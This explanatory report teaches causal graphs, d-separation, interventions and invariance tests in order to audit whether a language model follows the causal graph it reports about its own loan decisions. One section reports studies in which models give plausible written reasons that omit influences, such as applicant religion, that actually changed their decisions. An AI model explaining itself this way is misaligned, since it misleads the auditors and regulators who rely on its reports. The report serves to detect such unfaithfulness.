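# Testing an AI Model's Behaviour Against the Causal Graph It Reports About Itself

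## What does a causal graph say, and what does it mean for an AI model to report one about itself?

A causal graph is a diagram of what influences what. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first variable is a direct cause of the second. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use these diagrams to state their assumptions about a system and work out what those assumptions imply for data. The method grew out of work by the geneticist Sewall Wright and the economist Philip Wright in the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of its current mathematics, and epidemiologists began adopting the formal theory in 1999.

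A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also produce a causal graph, including one about its own decisions. An auditor asks the model which factors drive its answers on some task, and the model outputs a list of variables and arrows. Because a causal graph implies predictions that observations can contradict, the auditor can change the inputs and check whether the model's answers match those predictions.

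### Nodes, arrows and equations

This report uses an invented example throughout, in which a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. When asked what drives its decisions, the model reports five arrows: Postcode → Income, Income → Debt ratio, Income → Credit history, Debt ratio → Decision, and Credit history → Decision. The debt ratio is the applicant's debt payments as a share of income, the credit history is the record of past repayments, and the decision is to approve or reject the application.

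The direct causes of a variable are its parents, so Decision has two parents, Debt ratio and Credit history. An ancestor is a direct or indirect cause, and a descendant is a direct or indirect effect. Postcode is an ancestor of every other variable in the graph, and Decision is a descendant of every other variable. Income is a mediator between Postcode and Decision, meaning a variable through which a cause acts. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, justify the ban on loops on the grounds that the future cannot cause the past. When two variables affect each other over time, as debts and credit records do, the graph needs a separate node for each variable at each date.

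Behind the picture stands a set of equations. In the textbook treatment by Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, every variable is a function of its parents plus a noise term, written ε:

- Postcode := ε₁
- Income := f₂(Postcode, ε₂)
- Debt ratio := f₃(Income, ε₃)
- Credit history := f₄(Income, ε₄)
- Decision := f₅(Debt ratio, Credit history, ε₅)

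The functions may have any shape. The noise covers everything else that affects a variable, such as schooling or luck for income. The noise terms must be independent of one another, so the graph must include any common cause of two of its variables. A long illness would be such a cause if it both increased an applicant's debts and damaged their repayment record.

The equations imply that the probability of any complete set of values is a product with one factor per variable: P(postcode) × P(income | postcode) × P(debt ratio | income) × P(credit history | income) × P(decision | debt ratio, credit history), where the bar means "given". If each variable had only two possible values, an unrestricted table of probabilities for the five variables would have 31 free numbers, while this product would have 11. Most such tables do not fit the product, and data from a system that followed one of those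 would be evidence against the graph.

### Why the missing arrows matter most

An arrow by itself is a weak claim because, as Tennant and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify the sign, size or shape of the effect. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, advise epidemiologists to draw an arrow whenever they suspect a direct effect on at least one individual, or are unwilling to assume that there is none. Debt ratio → Decision would be correct even if the ratio changed the decision on only one application in a million. The two variables might even look unrelated in the data, because effects in opposite directions can cancel.

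Leaving out an arrow between two variables is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it means that neither variable directly affects the other for anybody. Five variables form ten pairs, and the loan graph has arrows for five of them. The other five are Postcode and Debt ratio, Postcode and Credit history, Postcode and Decision, Income and Decision, and Debt ratio and Credit history. Postcode can still affect the decision, but only through income, which affects debt ratio and credit history. The graph therefore implies that if two applicants have the same debt ratio and credit history, differences in their postcodes or incomes make no difference to the decision, though the claim about income might be harder to believe.

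A graph with all ten arrows could not be refuted this way, and would be consistent with any pattern in observed data. Researchers seldom draw every possible arrow. Among 144 published graphs from health research, Tennant and colleagues found that the median graph contained 46% of the possible arrows, and only four contained them all.

### Three ways to read a reported graph

An epidemiologist who draws Postcode → Income means that where people live affects what they earn. The same arrow could mean at least three things when a language model produces it in answer to a question about itself.

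An arrow in the graph could be a claim about the world. Researchers already ask language models whether one real-world variable causes another. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, cite evidence that the answers often come from memorised, frequently stated relations. Bank records or a labour economist could show whether the arrow is right. How the model treats loan applications is irrelevant to whether it is right.

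The graph could instead describe the model's hidden computation, the steps between reading an application and answering. Researchers construct graphs of this sort themselves rather than asking the model for them. Some of these graphs trace the influence of individual components inside the network. Others, like those of Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues, trace the influence of concepts. They have a model rewrite texts so that one concept changes while the others stay the same, then infer from many rewrites which concepts affect the prediction. Whether a graph that the model states matches its inner workings is a separate and harder question.

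For an audit, the most important way to read the graph is as a public commitment about how the model will decide. The 2026 position paper *Before Normative and Moral Alignment* calls this a "public causal contract". It is similar to a lender's published criteria, which applicants can hold the lender to without knowing how its staff think.

The position paper lists what such a contract declares: permitted influences, here the debt ratio and the credit history; claimed irrelevancies, such as postcode once those two are known; and inadmissible late evidence, meaning information that arises only after the decision. If a test file included a letter about missed payments on the loan under review, the model would have to ignore it, because the letter is an effect of the approval. A graph can exclude the letter because its arrows have a direction, but a list of factors correlated with default could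 not, since the letter is an excellent predictor.

The model follows its reported graph only if its later decisions match what the graph implies, apart from ordinary variation between queries. It must make those decisions without the graph in the prompt, because otherwise the auditor would mostly learn how well the model follows instructions. *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?*, a companion paper that puts this idea into practice, uses the term "falsifiable behavioral commitment".

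A model can follow the causal graph it reports and still make bad decisions. If a model reported Postcode → Decision and marked down certain neighbourhoods, it would be faithful to its graph, and a regulator could object to the graph itself. The position paper calls a graph that the model does not follow "an ornament". Even if such a graph is unobjectionable, reporting it is worse in one respect, because the regulator has no accurate account of the model's behaviour to object to.

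Others have proposed similar ideas without using graphs. Shi, Li and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, ask models how they would behave if the input were different and treat the replies as claims. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) defines "self-faithfulness" for any decision-maker, meaning that if it names a condition as pivotal, changing that condition should change the outcome. For example, a patient rejected from a clinical trial because it accepts only stage IV cancer should become eligible on reaching stage IV. Calling a condition pivotal in a particular case is a stronger claim than drawing an arrow, which requires only that the factor affect the outcome in at least one case. But a graph commits the decision-maker to ignoring every factor it leaves out, which a list of pivotal conditions does not do.

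It is enough for the audit that a bank or a regulator might rely on the report, even if "contract" seems too strong a word for text that a model produced on request. A more practical difficulty is that the first three arrows in the loan graph are not about decisions. If the application states the applicant's income, the model has no reason to infer it from the postcode. Read as a commitment, Postcode → Income can only concern what the model would guess about income when the application leaves it blank. An auditor who wants commitments about decisions should ask for them explicitly, because the model may otherwise describe causes and effects in the housing market.

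### Why test the report at all

A model's account of itself can be convincing but wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) separates plausibility, how persuasive or human-like an explanation appears, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what produced the decision. A loan experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two can differ. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, pairs of applications with identical finances that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first application because of its debt-to-income ratio and approved the second because good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither answer cited religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often,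 and where the decision flipped, its written reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. A graph drawn from that reasoning would usually be wrong, because it would have no arrow from Religion to Decision. All seven models in the study had at least one unmentioned influence of this kind on loan decisions, with effects of between 1.5 and 6 percentage points.

A model's self-reports can help predict its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had other models predict how 18 language models would answer a slightly altered question, with and without seeing the explanation for the original answer. Seeing the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. In 5 to 15% of cases, however, the explanation was misleading, and every predictor that saw it got the answer wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 was given a choice between letting four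 men die and swerving into four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped.

Larger models explain themselves more accurately on some tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten older open-weight models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own verdict on it, then checked whether the verdict did reverse. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in the success rate. When the models had to name their key evidence first, their edits matched human judgement better but reversed the verdict less often. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the leading commercial models. It is sensible to assume that a model's report about itself carries information, but nobody can tell how much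 without checking.

### Independence, and how to tell it from chance

Many of the checks test for conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if learning X gives no further information about Y once Z is known. In the loan graph, every route from Postcode to Decision runs through Income, so the graph implies Postcode ⊥ Decision | Income. The general rule for reading such statements off a graph is called d-separation. The following invented counts for 1,000 applications fit the claim exactly.

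| Income | Postcode | Applications | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | North | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| High | South | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Low | North | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Low | South | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| All | North | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| All | South | 500 | 200 | 40% |

Within each income group, there is no difference between northern and southern applicants. The gap in the last two rows looks like discrimination against the South, but it arises entirely because more southern applicants have low incomes, which the graph allows. With real incomes, two bands would be too crude, because northerners in the "high" band might still earn more than southerners in it, and a gap could remain even if the graph were right.

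Real counts rarely match this neatly, so the auditor needs a way to tell violations from chance. The null hypothesis is the statement under test, here that postcode makes no difference among applicants with the same income. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as far from what it predicts as the data observed. If the model had approved 70 of the 100 high-income southerners instead of 80, a standard comparison of the two high-income rows would give a p-value of about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Reading this as a 3% chance that the graph is right is a common mistake, which *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* calls the "inverse fallacy".

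Power is the probability that a test detects a violation of a given size. With 400 northern and 100 southern applications, the test just described would detect a true gap of ten percentage points (80% against 70%) a little less than six times in ten, and a gap of five points about one time in five.

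## Which independencies follow from a causal graph?

We concluded that postcode gives no further information about the decision once income is known by tracing routes through the loan graph. The rule of d-separation makes this tracing exact. It uses the three patterns that two neighbouring arrows can form around a middle variable: a chain, a fork or a collider.

### Chains, forks and colliders

In a chain, one variable affects another through a third, and holding the middle variable fixed makes the outer two independent. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (Textor, 2015), the manual for a program that analyses causal graphs, uses the chain Smoking → Tar in the lungs → Lung cancer. Smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers, but if smoking acts only through tar, the two groups get it equally often among people with equal tar deposits.

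In a fork, the middle variable causes both of the others. People who carry matches get lung cancer more often because smoking leads to both (Matches ← Smoking → Lung cancer). Among smokers, or among non-smokers, those who carry matches are no more likely to get lung cancer than those who don't.

A collider, a middle variable that both arrows point into, works the opposite way, because the outer variables can be independent until someone fixes the middle one. The loan graph contains Debt ratio → Decision ← Credit history. Suppose 400 applicants have the same income, with 100 in each combination of high or low debt ratio and good or bad credit history, so the two variables are unrelated. The model rejects anyone with a high debt ratio or a bad credit history. Of the 300 people it rejects, everyone with a low debt ratio has a bad credit history, compared with half of those with a high debt ratio.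 An auditor who studied only rejections would find a strong relation between the two variables, even though they are unrelated among all applicants. Selecting on an effect of the decision can also create such a relation. If most complaints to the bank come from rejected applicants, a file of complaints will show a similar pattern.

### The rule, applied to the loan graph

A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point, that visits no variable twice. A set of variables Z blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

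- The path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z.
- The path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them (the "d" stands for "directional"). Chernozhukov and colleagues give the theorem that d-separation implies X is independent of Y given Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, whatever functions and noise distributions lie behind the graph. Z may be empty, in which case X and Y are independent with nothing held fixed.

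The loan graph has five missing arrows, and each gives an independence:

- Postcode ⊥ Debt ratio | Income. Income blocks the chain Postcode → Income → Debt ratio. The only other path is Postcode → Income → Credit history → Decision ← Debt ratio. Income blocks this one too, and the collider at Decision would have blocked it anyway.
- Postcode ⊥ Credit history | Income. The argument is the same, with debt ratio and credit history swapped.
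- Debt ratio ⊥ Credit history | Income. Income is the middle of the fork Debt ratio ← Income → Credit history. The other path, Debt ratio → Decision ← Credit history, has a collider at Decision, which is not in the set.
- Postcode ⊥ Decision | Income. The two paths run through debt ratio and through credit history, and both start with Postcode → Income.
- Income ⊥ Decision | Debt ratio, Credit history. One path runs through each of these two variables, so it takes both to block them.

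Debt ratio and credit history together also separate Postcode from Decision, without income. The loan graph implies 17 independencies, counting every pair of variables and every set that separates them. Adding a variable to a set can make independent variables dependent. Debt ratio and credit history are independent given income, but not in general given income and the decision, because the decision is a collider.

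Verma and Pearl (1990) proved in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that every missing arrow implies at least one conditional independence if the data include all the variables. When two variables have no arrow between them, their combined parents always d-separate them. No set of variables can d-separate two variables that are joined by an arrow.

### Why a few tests are enough

An auditor does not need to test all 17 independencies separately. Probability theory alone, with no graph, allows anyone to write the probability of a complete set of values as

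The joint probability P(postcode, income, debt ratio, credit history, decision) equals P(postcode) × P(income | postcode) × P(debt ratio | postcode, income) × P(credit history | postcode, income, debt ratio) × P(decision | postcode, income, debt ratio, credit history).

The graph implies the shorter product given earlier, in general notation P(v) = ∏ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ), where v is the full set of values. To get from the long product to the short one, delete everything after the bars except the parents. Each deletion is an independence claim:

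- Debt ratio ⊥ Postcode | Income
- Credit history ⊥ {Postcode, Debt ratio} | Income
- Decision ⊥ {Postcode, Income} | Debt ratio, Credit history

If every variable has two possible values, these three claims remove 2, 6 and 12 free numbers, which accounts for the whole drop from 31 to 11. A distribution that satisfies all three can be written as the graph's product, so it also satisfies every other independence that the graph implies.

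The local Markov property expresses the same idea without ordering the variables: each variable is independent of its non-descendants, given its parents. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that this property, the product formula and the full list of independencies from d-separation are equivalent, so a distribution that satisfies any one of them satisfies all three.

The claim Postcode ⊥ Decision | Income is not among the three deletions, but it follows from them. To find the approval rate for a given postcode and income, average over the possible debt ratios and credit histories:

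P(decision | postcode, income) = Σ P(decision | debt ratio, credit history) × P(debt ratio | income) × P(credit history | income),

where the sum runs over all combinations of debt ratio and credit history. Postcode does not appear on the right, so it makes no difference on the left.

The calculation also assumes that postcode is unrelated to debt ratio and credit history among people with the same income. This assumption is about the applicants, not the model, and could mislead an auditor. If southerners carried more debt than northerners on the same income, approval rates would differ by postcode within income groups even if the model used only the two factors it reported. The claim Decision ⊥ {Postcode, Income} | Debt ratio, Credit history is a better test of the model because it concerns only how the model turns an application into a decision.

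### Two kinds of short list

The number of tests this avoids grows with the size of the graph. The graph of 11 signalling proteins in the course notes *Testing causal graphs* implies 7,182 independencies between pairs of variables, but only 37 pairs have no arrow between them.

Software for causal graphs offers two main kinds of short list of independencies. According to the documentation of *query_conditional_independence*, a function in the statistical language R, a "basis set" contains one statement for each variable that has non-descendants other than its parents. The loan graph has three such variables. The other kind of list has at least one statement per missing arrow, each using the smallest conditioning set available, like the five statements above. The basis set can be shorter, but its statements involve groups of variables, which can make the statistical tests harder. Each statement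 in the missing-arrow list is about two variables, so a failed test identifies a particular pair.

Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* that one test per missing arrow is enough only if the distribution has two further properties, intersection and composition, while the local Markov property is enough for any distribution. Intersection holds whenever every combination of values has a positive probability. Composition means that if X is independent of A and also independent of B, it is independent of A and B taken together. Normally distributed variables have this second property, but yes-or-no variables may not.

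A model could satisfy every statement on the missing-arrow list while still using postcode, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose that in every income group half the applicants live in the North, half have a high debt ratio, and postcode, debt ratio and credit history are all unrelated. The model approves 90% of northerners with low debt ratios and 90% of southerners with high ones, but only 10% of everyone else. Within every income group, northerners and southerners both have an approval rate of 50%, so Postcode ⊥ Decision | Income holds, as do the other four statements on the list. Yet postcode changes the chance of approval by 80 percentage points for every applicant. Testing the basis set reveals this effect, because it requires comparing northerners and southerners with the same debt ratio and credit history.

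The conditioning sets therefore matter as well as the pairs. *Unifying Markov Properties for Graphical Models* (2016) gives an example with five variables in a line, where each conditioning set separates its pair but the statements together do not entail everything the graph implies. R Documentation's *Basis set of a DAG* uses the name "basis set" for a different, safer list, which has one statement per missing arrow, conditional on the parents of both variables. For the loan graph, this list includes a test of Postcode against Decision given debt ratio and credit history, which would expose the model just described. The list also produces independent test statistics, which are easier to combine. It still needs the composition property in general, since credit history could depend on postcode and debt ratio in the same criss-cross way.

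### When some variables are hidden

Bank records rarely contain every common cause. When some variables are hidden, the usual short list of independence tests no longer works, because each test conditions on a variable's parents and some parents are missing from the data.

Jeong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a graph of ten variables. If all ten are observed, the graph implies 35,787 independencies, including those between groups of variables. Jeong and colleagues say that 11 of these need testing, though their list has ten, one for each variable. If three variables are hidden, 753 independencies remain among the other seven, and 5 of them need testing.

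Dropping the tests that condition on hidden variables leaves two tests instead of those five, and a completely different system, with a single arrow from H to A, could pass both. Getting all five requires conditioning on observed variables in place of the hidden parents. In the example, H has one observed parent, D, and shares hidden causes with both C and D. Conditioning on C and D blocks some paths to H but opens others, because C is a collider between its parent B and a cause it shares with H. Conditioning on B as well blocks the opened paths. This gives H ⊥ {A, E, F} | B, C, D, which involves only observed variables.

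The number of tests can still be large. If the biggest group of variables connected by hidden common causes has s members, a graph of n variables needs at most on the order of n × 2ˢ tests, compared with 4ⁿ for checking every implied independence. Jeong and colleagues' algorithm finished within an hour on many graphs of up to 80 variables, but ran out of time on some with 70.

### Constraints that are not independencies

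Hidden variables can also affect the data in ways that no test of independence will detect. For example, in a simpler loan graph, Postcode → Income → Debt ratio → Decision, a long illness might affect both income and the decision. The applicant's letter, which the model reads, mentions the illness, but the auditor's data do not include it.

The only independence among the four recorded variables is Postcode ⊥ Debt ratio | Income. Postcode and Decision have no arrow between them, but no set of recorded variables separates them. If the auditor conditions on neither income nor debt ratio, the chain from Postcode to Decision stays open. Conditioning on income, or on its descendant debt ratio, opens the path Postcode → Income ← Illness → Decision.

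There is still something to test. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, derive it for a graph of this shape. Multiply P(decision | postcode, income, debt ratio) by P(income | postcode), and add up the results over all incomes. With the illness written in, the total is

Σ P(illness) × P(income | postcode, illness) × P(decision | debt ratio, illness),

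where the sum runs over incomes and over whether the applicant was ill. For sick and healthy applicants alike, the probabilities of the different incomes add up to one. This removes the middle factor and postcode with it. The total must therefore be the same for North and South at any given debt ratio. If the model also used postcode directly, the graph would imply exactly the same single independence, but the two totals could differ. Equalities of this kind are called Verma constraints, after Thomas Verma.

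If the debt ratio were missing from the data too, the graph would shrink to Postcode → Income → Decision, with the illness affecting the last two. This version implies no independencies at all, but in 1995 Pearl showed that graphs of this shape still rule out some data, through what are now called instrumental inequalities. With two income bands, one of them is

P(high income and approved | North) + P(high income and rejected | South) ≤ 1.

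According to the graph, what the model would decide about an applicant if they had a high income does not depend on postcode, and the illness is equally common in the North and the South. If every applicant had a high income, the model would therefore approve the same share, a, in both places. Northerners who have high incomes and are approved make up at most a of all northerners, and southerners who have high incomes and are rejected make up at most 1 − a of all southerners. These two shares can add up to at most one, so shares of 70% and 50% would refute the graph.

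This test is weak. If fewer than half the applicants in each place had high incomes, the sum would stay below one no matter how unfairly the model treated high-income southerners. *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* (Sachs, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) shows that with yes-or-no variables this graph implies four such inequalities and no other constraints. The paper's method produces complete lists of constraints for a broad class of graphs. A graph from quantum physics with six observed variables implies 53,792 inequalities, but Smoking → Tar → Lung cancer implies no constraints if a hidden trait affects both smoking and cancer, even though no arrow runs directly from smoking to cancer.

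### What independencies cannot show

A complete graph, with an arrow between every pair of variables, fits any data because it implies no independencies. Its product is the long product with nothing deleted. Five variables can be put in 120 orders, so there are 120 complete graphs of the five loan variables. A model that reported that everything influences everything would pass any audit based on independence, but its report would be useless because it implies no independencies to test.

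Adding a few unnecessary arrows to a correct graph also leaves its implied independencies true. If the model ignored credit history altogether, all five independencies implied by the loan graph would still hold, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another. To conclude from the graph that two variables must be related, the auditor would need the no-cancellation assumption, which is that the only independencies are those the graph implies.

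Independence tests also cannot determine the direction of many arrows. Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independencies, if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between unconnected variables. If the data include all the variables, no amount of observation can tell equivalent graphs apart. The chain from smoking through tar to cancer is equivalent to the same chain reversed, and also to a fork in which tar causes both smoking and cancer, so we need common sense to rule out the other two.

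The loan graph has three equivalents. All four graphs keep Debt ratio → Decision ← Credit history, because Decision is a collider and no arrow connects its two parents. The other arrows can be reversed as long as no more than one points into Income, since a second would create a new collider. For example, income could be a cause of postcode, because richer people can afford to live in different places. Which graph is correct matters little for auditing the decisions, because all four give the decision the same two parents, but it matters a lot for predicting whether moving people to a richer area would raise their incomes. An experiment that moved some people and not others could show this, but bank records could not, even if they covered every applicant in the country.

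## What follows from a graph when a variable is changed on purpose?

An experiment that moved people to different postcodes could show whether postcode affects income or income affects postcode, because the two graphs imply different results. Working out those results requires a way to distinguish setting a variable from observing it.

### Setting a variable instead of observing it

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside, so its usual causes no longer determine it. In the equations behind the loan graph, do(Income = high) replaces Income := f₂(Postcode, ε₂) with Income := high and leaves the other four equations unchanged. Pearl (2014) defines P(y | do(x)) as the probability of y in the altered system.

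*From Dependence to Causation* (2016) explains that observing only filters samples from an existing system, while intervening changes the mechanisms that produce them. Of the 1,000 loan applicants in the earlier table, 500 had high incomes, and 400 of those lived in the North. Filtering for high incomes therefore gives P(North | high income) = 80%. If a benefactor instead gave all 1,000 applicants a high income, the loan graph implies that 500 would still live in the North, because income does not affect postcode. So P(North | do(high income)) = 50%.

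To predict everything else after the benefactor's gift, take the graph's product of probabilities and delete the factor for income:

P(postcode, debt ratio, credit history, decision | do(income = high)) = P(postcode) × P(debt ratio | high income) × P(credit history | high income) × P(decision | debt ratio, credit history).

In general, P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ), where the product leaves out the variables that the intervention sets. Any set of values v that is inconsistent with x has probability zero. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) calls this formula the truncated factorisation, the g-formula or the manipulated density.

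The formula assumes that changing one variable's mechanism leaves all the other mechanisms as they were. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy when it concerns equations and modularity when it concerns graphs. It would fail if the bank tightened its lending rules because its applicants had suddenly become rich. Records alone can't establish modularity. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a product can fit the observed data but become invalid once someone controls one of the variables.

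### Telling cause from effect

The records fit both directions of the arrow between postcode and income. If the arrow runs from postcode to income, the share of applicants who are northerners with high incomes is P(North) × P(high | North) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. If it runs from income to postcode, the share is P(high) × P(North | high) = 0.5 × 0.8, which is also 40%. The two directions also give equal shares for each of the other three combinations.

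Suppose a researcher assigns people to the North or the South by tossing a coin. Under Postcode → Income, the truncated factorisation keeps P(income | postcode), so incomes change with the assigned region. Under Income → Postcode, it keeps P(income) and deletes P(postcode | income), so incomes stay as they were.

| | If Postcode → Income | If Income → Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| High incomes among northerners in the records | 80% | 80% |
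| High incomes among southerners in the records | 20% | 20% |
| High incomes among people moved to the North | 80% | 50% |
| High incomes among people moved to the South | 20% | 50% |
| Approval rate among people moved to the North | 70% | 55% |
| Approval rate among people moved to the South | 40% | 55% |

If 500 people are sent to each area, we would expect 400 high incomes in one and 100 in the other under Postcode → Income, but 250 in each under Income → Postcode. Even a small experiment would distinguish these outcomes. Equal incomes after the move would rule out Postcode → Income but would not prove Income → Postcode, because a hidden common cause, such as the family someone was born into, could also explain the pattern in the records. To test Income → Postcode, the researcher would have to change people's incomes and see whether they moved.

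### Three implications of any causal graph

The truncated factorisation implies that changing a variable X does not affect its non-descendants. This follows from summing the product over all values of X's descendants, starting with those with no outgoing arrows. The probabilities of a variable's values, given its parents, sum to one, so each descendant's factor disappears in turn. Only the factors for non-descendants remain, and none of them contains X, because any variable with X as a parent would be a descendant. For example, correcting an error in someone's credit history should not change their postcode, income or debt ratio.

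The graph also implies that a variable whose parents are all held fixed does not respond to changes in any other non-descendant. If an auditor sets postcode, income, debt ratio and credit history, the only factor left in the product is P(decision | debt ratio, credit history). Postcode and income do not appear in it, so changing only those two must leave the approval rate the same.

This is the interventional version of the claim Decision ⊥ {Postcode, Income} | Debt ratio, Credit history, and it is easier to test when some variables are hidden. In the earlier example with an unrecorded illness, the auditor had to calculate a complicated total for North and for South and compare the two. That total equals P(decision | do(postcode), do(debt ratio)), so an auditor who can set both variables can measure it directly.

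The truncated factorisation also implies invariance, which means that the rule linking a variable to its parents is the same in every setting where nobody has intervened on the variable itself. Suppose the model approves applicants exactly when they have both a low debt ratio and a good credit history. All high-income applicants have low debt ratios, and 80% of them have good credit histories. Among low-income applicants, 60% have low debt ratios and 50% have good credit histories, independently of each other. The model then approves 80% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income applicants, as in the earlier table.

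A debt-relief scheme now raises the share of low-income applicants who have low debt ratios from 60% to 80%. The approval rate for low-income applicants rises from 30% to 40%, so the relation between income and the decision has changed. The decision still depends on its two parents in the same way, because the model approves the same combinations of debt ratio and credit history as before.

### Later repayment

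Some implications can be tested only by intervening. Suppose we add a sixth variable to the loan graph, Later repayment, which records whether the bank has received repayments on the loan a year after the decision. It has an arrow from Decision, because only people who get the loan can repay it. It also has arrows from Debt ratio and Credit history, because people with heavy debts or a record of missed payments are less likely to repay.

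Past records show a strong association between the decision and later repayment. Suppose 550 of the 1,000 applicants got a loan and 500 of them made repayments. Then everyone who made repayments had been approved, compared with only 50 of the 500 who made none. Decision is not a descendant of Later repayment, so the graph implies that P(approved | do(repayments made)) is still 55%. Adding "the applicant made all repayments in the first year" to an application must therefore not change the model's decision, even though that sentence would have predicted approval in the records.

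No test of independence in the records can check the direction of the arrow between Decision and Later repayment, because reversing it gives a Markov equivalent graph, one that implies the same independencies. If the graph had no arrows from Debt ratio and Credit history to Later repayment, the records would contain evidence of the direction, because debt ratio would be unrelated to repayment among approved applicants. But leaving out those arrows would mean assuming that heavily indebted borrowers repay as reliably as everyone else, which is implausible.

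Records of ordinary use also contain no cases in which the model sees a repayment outcome before it decides. To learn how it would respond to one, an auditor has to include the outcome in the application. If the approval rate rose from 55% to 75% when applications mentioned successful repayments, the model would be using information that its reported graph excludes.

### Finding a variable's parents through invariance

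Invariance can also help find a variable's parents when nobody has reported a graph. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with data from two or more settings, which they call environments, and a target variable whose direct causes they want to find. Their method has three steps:

1. For every subset S of the candidate causes, test the null hypothesis that the same rule links S to the target in all environments.
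2. Accept every set for which the test does not reject the hypothesis at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Report only the variables that belong to all the accepted sets.

The paper mainly treats linear models. For these, the hypothesis is that the target equals a weighted sum of the variables in S plus noise, with the same weights and noise distribution in every environment. One version of the test fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether the mean and variance of its errors differ between environments.

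In the loan example, the decision has four candidate causes, which form 16 subsets, including the empty set. Suppose the environments are the periods before and after the debt-relief scheme, with enough data to detect any change. The test rejects Income alone, because the approval rate of low-income applicants went up. It accepts Debt ratio with Credit history, the true parents. But it also accepts Debt ratio with Income, because half of low-income applicants with low debt ratios get approved in both periods. Debt ratio is the only variable shared by all six sets the test accepts, so the method reports debt ratio and leaves out credit history.

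A third environment can fill the gap. Suppose a credit agency deletes old missed payments, which raises the share of low-income applicants with good credit histories from 50% to 70%. The approval rate for low-income applicants with low debt ratios also rises from 50% to 70%, so the test rejects the set containing only debt ratio and income. The four remaining sets all contain both debt ratio and credit history, so the method reports those two variables.

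The guarantee is P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α, where Ŝ is the reported set and S* is the true set of parents. If the test accepts S*, everything in the intersection must belong to S*, and the test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α. The guarantee depends only on the test of S*, so it needs no correction for the number of subsets. Failing to reject a wrong set can remove true causes from Ŝ but cannot add false ones.

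However, the method's answer may be incomplete or empty. With only one environment, the method has nothing to compare and identifies no causes. In gene-knockout data that Peters and colleagues analysed, the activity of one gene varied more when researchers had disabled other genes than when they had not. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the activity of a second gene. From those two tests alone, the method could return only the second gene or nothing.

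The researchers do not need to know which variables changed between environments, but the changes must not act directly on the target. Replacing the loan model halfway through would break this condition. A hidden common cause of the decision and its parents could also break it. A bank with only one set of records could split them into environments by application date, which the decision cannot affect, but not by later repayment, which it does affect.

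An auditor with a reported graph has an easier job because they need to test only one set of variables, the parents that the model reported for its decision. As with tests of independence, a report that added unnecessary parents to the true ones would also pass.

### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

Changing an agent's environment and watching its decisions can show that the agent has learned a causal model, as well as what its decisions depend on. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and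 how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem measures performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected payoff and the best achievable one. If regret is zero under every change in the set, the agent's choices determine the exact graph and probabilities for all the variables that influence its payoff, directly or indirectly. If regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most roughly proportional to it, and the recovered graph may omit weak arrows. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find choices with low regret.

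An observer can recover the model by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a small example with two variables, X and Y, each 0 or 1. The agent guesses Y and earns a point if it is right. The observer does not see X or Y but can tell the agent that X will be set to 0 with probability q, with Y left to respond as usual, and that otherwise Y will be set to 1. The agent guesses 1 when q is low but switches to 0 when q is high, because Y is usually 0 when X is 0.

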